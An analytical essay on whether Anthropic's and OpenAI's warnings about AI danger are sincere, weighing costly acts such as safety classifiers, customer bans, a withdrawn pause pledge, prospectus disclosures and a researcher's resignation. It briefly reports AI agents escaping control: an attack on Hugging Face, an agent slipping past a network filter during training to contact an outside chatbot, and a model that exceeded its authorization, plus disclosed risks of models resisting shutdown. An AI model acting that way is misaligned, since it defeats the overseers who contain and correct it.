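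OpenAI first acted on such a fear in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. The announcement drew a lot of publicity, which some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking. A month later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing.

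OpenAI had nothing on sale when it withheld GPT-2, so it lost some goodwill among researchers but no sales. A self-interested laboratory that wanted to look powerful might also have withheld the model, but it would have had less reason to publish the full version nine months later, as OpenAI did. However, OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, closed in 2020 and sold access to it, so the episode is weak evidence in either direction. Neither the GPT-2 release nor the two papers dealt mainly with biological weapons.

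### Filters that cost money

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The most expensive part is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read a user's request and Claude's answer and stop the exchange if it seems likely to help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic had reported in January 2025 that one version needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

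Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a third of that spending went on running such models for customers, 5% of that third would be about $120 million. The cost of wrongful refusals is harder to estimate, but if Claude refuses a biologist's ordinary question, the biologist may take the next one to a competitor.

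The commercial explanation for the safeguards is also good. A company whose product helped cause a massacre could face ruinous lawsuits, whatever its founders believed. Businesses also like predictable software. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune enterprises want models that are easy to control. OpenAI added comparable biological safeguards to a product in July 2025. If a sincere company had a 90% chance of installing the filters, a self-interested one had a 60% chance, and the two kinds of company were equally likely to begin with, then seeing the filters raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 60%.

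Anthropic's decision to keep its filters is better evidence of its motives than its decision to add them. It already had the publicity by the summer of 2025, but it kept paying for the filters and refusing customers' requests. Amodei has warned that competition could tempt companies to remove such filters to save money. Kreps raised the same concern about competition from cheap Chinese open models that answer almost anything, and asked whether American companies will "start to rethink some of those guardrails". So far Anthropic has made its filters stricter, although officials demanded some of the changes as a condition of restoring Fable 5.

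### Customers turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic voluntarily stopped selling Claude to any business that was more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it does not serve, even if the business operated elsewhere. Amodei later put the cost at several hundred million dollars in revenue. A loss of $300 million a year would equal about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

But Anthropic also had business reasons for the ban. Some of the excluded customers belonged to groups that develop competing models and might have trained them on Claude's answers. The ban came two months after the Pentagon award, when Anthropic wanted to look like a trustworthy supplier to the government. The net loss may also have been smaller than Amodei's figure if some customers kept using Claude through resellers.

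Even if the sacrifice was sincere, it is evidence of a fear of China's government and little evidence of a fear of terrorists and pathogens. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, which may have cost it billions, was the most expensive act of caution by any of these companies, but it concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. The restricted release of Mythos, which delayed sales of Anthropic's best model, was about hacking. Anthropic has therefore shown several times that it will lose money over a danger it has named, but its direct spending on the biological danger is much smaller.

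### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's clearest sacrifices came in 2026, after it lost control of its own agents. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said that, until it was confident in additional safeguards, it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools.

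On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a week earlier, and thezvi judged it clearly the best model on offer.

OpenAI's August pause is only modest evidence of sincerity, because self-interest could also explain it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company faced a Senate inquiry and possible lawsuits, and another break-in would have made both worse. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before any customer had the model. Self-interest could still have played a part, since a company seeking money from investors would not want to sell a model that ignores its instructions.

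Sam Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, which analysts had expected to raise at least $60 billion. He told Fortune that a listing in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. But Globes says OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. The company could also still raise money privately, and by November it was seeking $30 billion in what observers expected to be its last private round before a listing.

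### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at around $4 billion. The policy included a promise to pause development if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the policy that really bound the company.

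Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with more general descriptions. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". A year later SaferAI cut the score to 1.7. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion that same month.

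Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider pausing only if it led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports and safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

The serious argument for withdrawing the pledge is Amodei's argument against slowing down alone, that a less careful company may take the lead. A sincere company could have accepted it. But the argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and the company found it more persuasive as stopping became more expensive. If a sincere company were half as likely as a self-interested one to withdraw the pledge, the withdrawal would lower the probability that the company was sincere from 50% to 33%. That would cancel the effect of the single costly act in the example.

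The withdrawal also makes the original pledge look less impressive. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the company has to pause, and Anthropic dropped it before that happened. Still, the pledge helped to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI in 2023. That same week in February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense, so the company does not always abandon its principles when they cost money.

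Anthropic has also kept racing. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei argued that the industry should slow down. One of his main reasons was the growing use of AI to build better AI, yet thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making that the company's central business plan. The company tells investors that rivals will overtake it if it doesn't pursue this plan. It has unilaterally accepted outside evaluators, but thezvi concludes that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

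Anthropic's contracts make stopping harder still. According to thezvi's account, it has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them. A company that expected to pause alone would be unwise to sign such contracts. They are strong evidence that Anthropic did not expect to halt its growth because of its fears, though they do not prove that those fears are insincere.

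### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares, who can sue if it leaves out or misstates something important. For that reason, The State of AI distinguishes the prospectus from Anthropic's earlier talk of danger, which carried little risk for the company and worked well as advertising.

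Anthropic's IPO filing repeats the warning that people could misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing is about risks, including models that resist being shut down or develop too fast for the company to test.

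These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a company may lose a lawsuit for omitting a risk but seldom gets into trouble for listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A self-interested company would also have listed the danger, on its lawyers' advice, if its product might help make a weapon.

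Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said it might face investigations that similar companies do not, or do worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

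Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic named the Pentagon's ban and June's export controls as examples of government actions that could harm it. The company said the ban might cause "material revenue losses".

This does not fit well with the idea that warnings had won Anthropic protection in Washington. By October its lawyers were listing its views on safety as a risk to the business, and the fact that it kept expressing them is modest evidence that it was sincere. But the risk section of a prospectus covers only what might go wrong, so if executives privately hoped that regulation would hold back competitors, they had no reason to say so there. They may also have expected a friendlier government. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution looked partly like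 preparation for the midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Warnings and the share price

Rolfes's other explanation was that the companies wanted to impress investors. The dates fit that explanation, at least for the 2026 warnings. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on June 1, and Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared in September, about six weeks before the company published a prospectus. The Associated Press found that Anthropic and OpenAI treated the public alarm that month as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

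The share sale may explain why the warnings grew louder, but it can't explain why they began, since Amodei had told the Senate about biological weapons three years earlier. It is also unclear whether fear attracts investors. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would spend to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) instead remarks on how much effort the company made to warn of disaster. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's public essays were more frightening than the document meant to sell its shares, the opposite of what Rolfes's theory predicts.

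*Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that AI companies' shares had fallen that autumn, partly because investors expected stricter oversight. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion, less than some investors had expected. A week later, it set the price at $83, about 6% above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). The warnings did not scare buyers away. It is impossible to say whether they helped, because Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year had grown from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion, which would have attracted investors by itself.

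### What the staff risked

Employees have less control over a company's message than executives do, and some have more to lose by speaking. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure that keeps any company from slowing down alone. Signing probably did them little harm, since they kept their jobs and Amodei soon said much the same. The statement is useful as evidence mainly because the signatories worked for competing companies, which makes it less likely that their concern came from one company's marketing plan.

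Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 with a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts.

He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry's success. But his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, because a researcher who only wanted money would have waited until November.

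Coxon's warning is weaker evidence about the companies. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet," according to *Follow the Power*, published by the hostile newsletter Amuse on X. He revealed no hidden incident or test result. He was also one person, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. His warning was about machines escaping human control, so it is little evidence of what his colleagues thought about pathogens.

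Other staff supported him but gave up less to do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems under control, agreed with Coxon and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making far more powerful AI safe (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10% unless governments or companies acted. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

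Neither man resigned. Hubinger's admission embarrassed his employer shortly before its listing, which a marketing department is unlikely to have wanted. But Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so the admission may not have put Hubinger's job at much risk.

### Was the resignation a publicity campaign?

Critics soon noticed how well organized Coxon's announcement was. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about it 18 minutes before he posted. Malone News, citing the Journal and TechCrunch, says he and Hubinger coordinated the timing of their statements. Several professional campaigners shared the posts within minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a philanthropist who funds campaigns on AI risk and has invested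 in Anthropic. The article also repeats a claim that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, which contradicts his own account.

The most damaging report about Coxon concerned his honesty. When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he replied, "Not at all." The publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been arranging interviews for him, and said it had seen an email in which the firm tried to book one. If the report is accurate, his answer was misleading. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays the report and notes that the report does not challenge his claims about AI.

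The Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives a milder account: Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and safety campaigners for advice. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially outspoken about safety, and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of training more powerful models. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes him as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who joined the companies and chose his moment. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

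Good publicity explains why so many people heard Coxon, but not why he gave up the shares. The critics would have a stronger case if Anthropic had arranged the campaign. Amuse on X argues that money connects Anthropic to the campaign, because Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first large funding round in 2021, is associated with a fund that supports groups that promoted the posts. But it concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. An advertisement for Anthropic would also be unlikely to include the claim that the company was behaving irresponsibly.

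### Believing what suits you

A company's claims can be sincere and still self-serving, since people can come to believe something because it suits them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 1995. They gave pairs of people the same documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident, assigned each person a side, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When participants learned their side before reading, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their side apparently read the evidence in that side's favor without intending to.

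AI executives have a financial reason to think that AI is safe, since dangerous products attract lawsuits and regulation. The leaders of Anthropic believe that AI is dangerous, which goes against that interest. But they also believe that careful people must therefore build it first, and this second belief suits them very well because it lets them earn a fortune from a technology they fear.

Coxon described something like this in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but feel obliged to continue because they are convinced that nobody else will act responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the dangers.

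Sacrifices can't distinguish a well-founded belief from one that people have talked themselves into, because people make sacrifices for both. A more useful test is whether the belief changes when their interests do. Anthropic's leaders have feared misuse fairly steadily since 2018, even as what they stood to gain changed greatly. Their view that it would be pointless for Anthropic to pause alone hardened after the company became very valuable. Self-interest therefore seems less likely to explain their fear of misuse than their argument for racing.

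### Founders, staff, lobbyists and investors

The evidence also differs between people inside a company. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the charge of simple greed, though the promise is weak evidence until they keep it. According to thezvi, a single share entrusted to them carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the founders to abandon caution, and shareholder pressure would be a poor excuse if they did.

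Malone News reports that Anthropic's employees made about $12 million in political donations this election cycle, up from $220,000 in the previous one, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million. Personal donations are more convincing evidence of belief than speeches. But many employees own shares that could gain from favorable rules, and they have become much richer, so the increase may not reflect stronger beliefs.

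Lobbyists are different because their job is to use whatever argument works. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for national safety rules and endorsing four California bills. He wrote, as quoted by Malone News, that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it. Lehane may well believe that AI is dangerous, but his essay is evidence of how quickly a company can use somebody else's fear to campaign for legislation.

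Most investors don't have to believe the warnings. Tallinn and Moskovitz are exceptions, since both spend heavily on reducing the risks of AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible in September, but in November Nvidia was among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale. If Anthropic's warnings lead to rules that protect its profits, Nvidia will benefit as much per share as the founders who gave the warnings.
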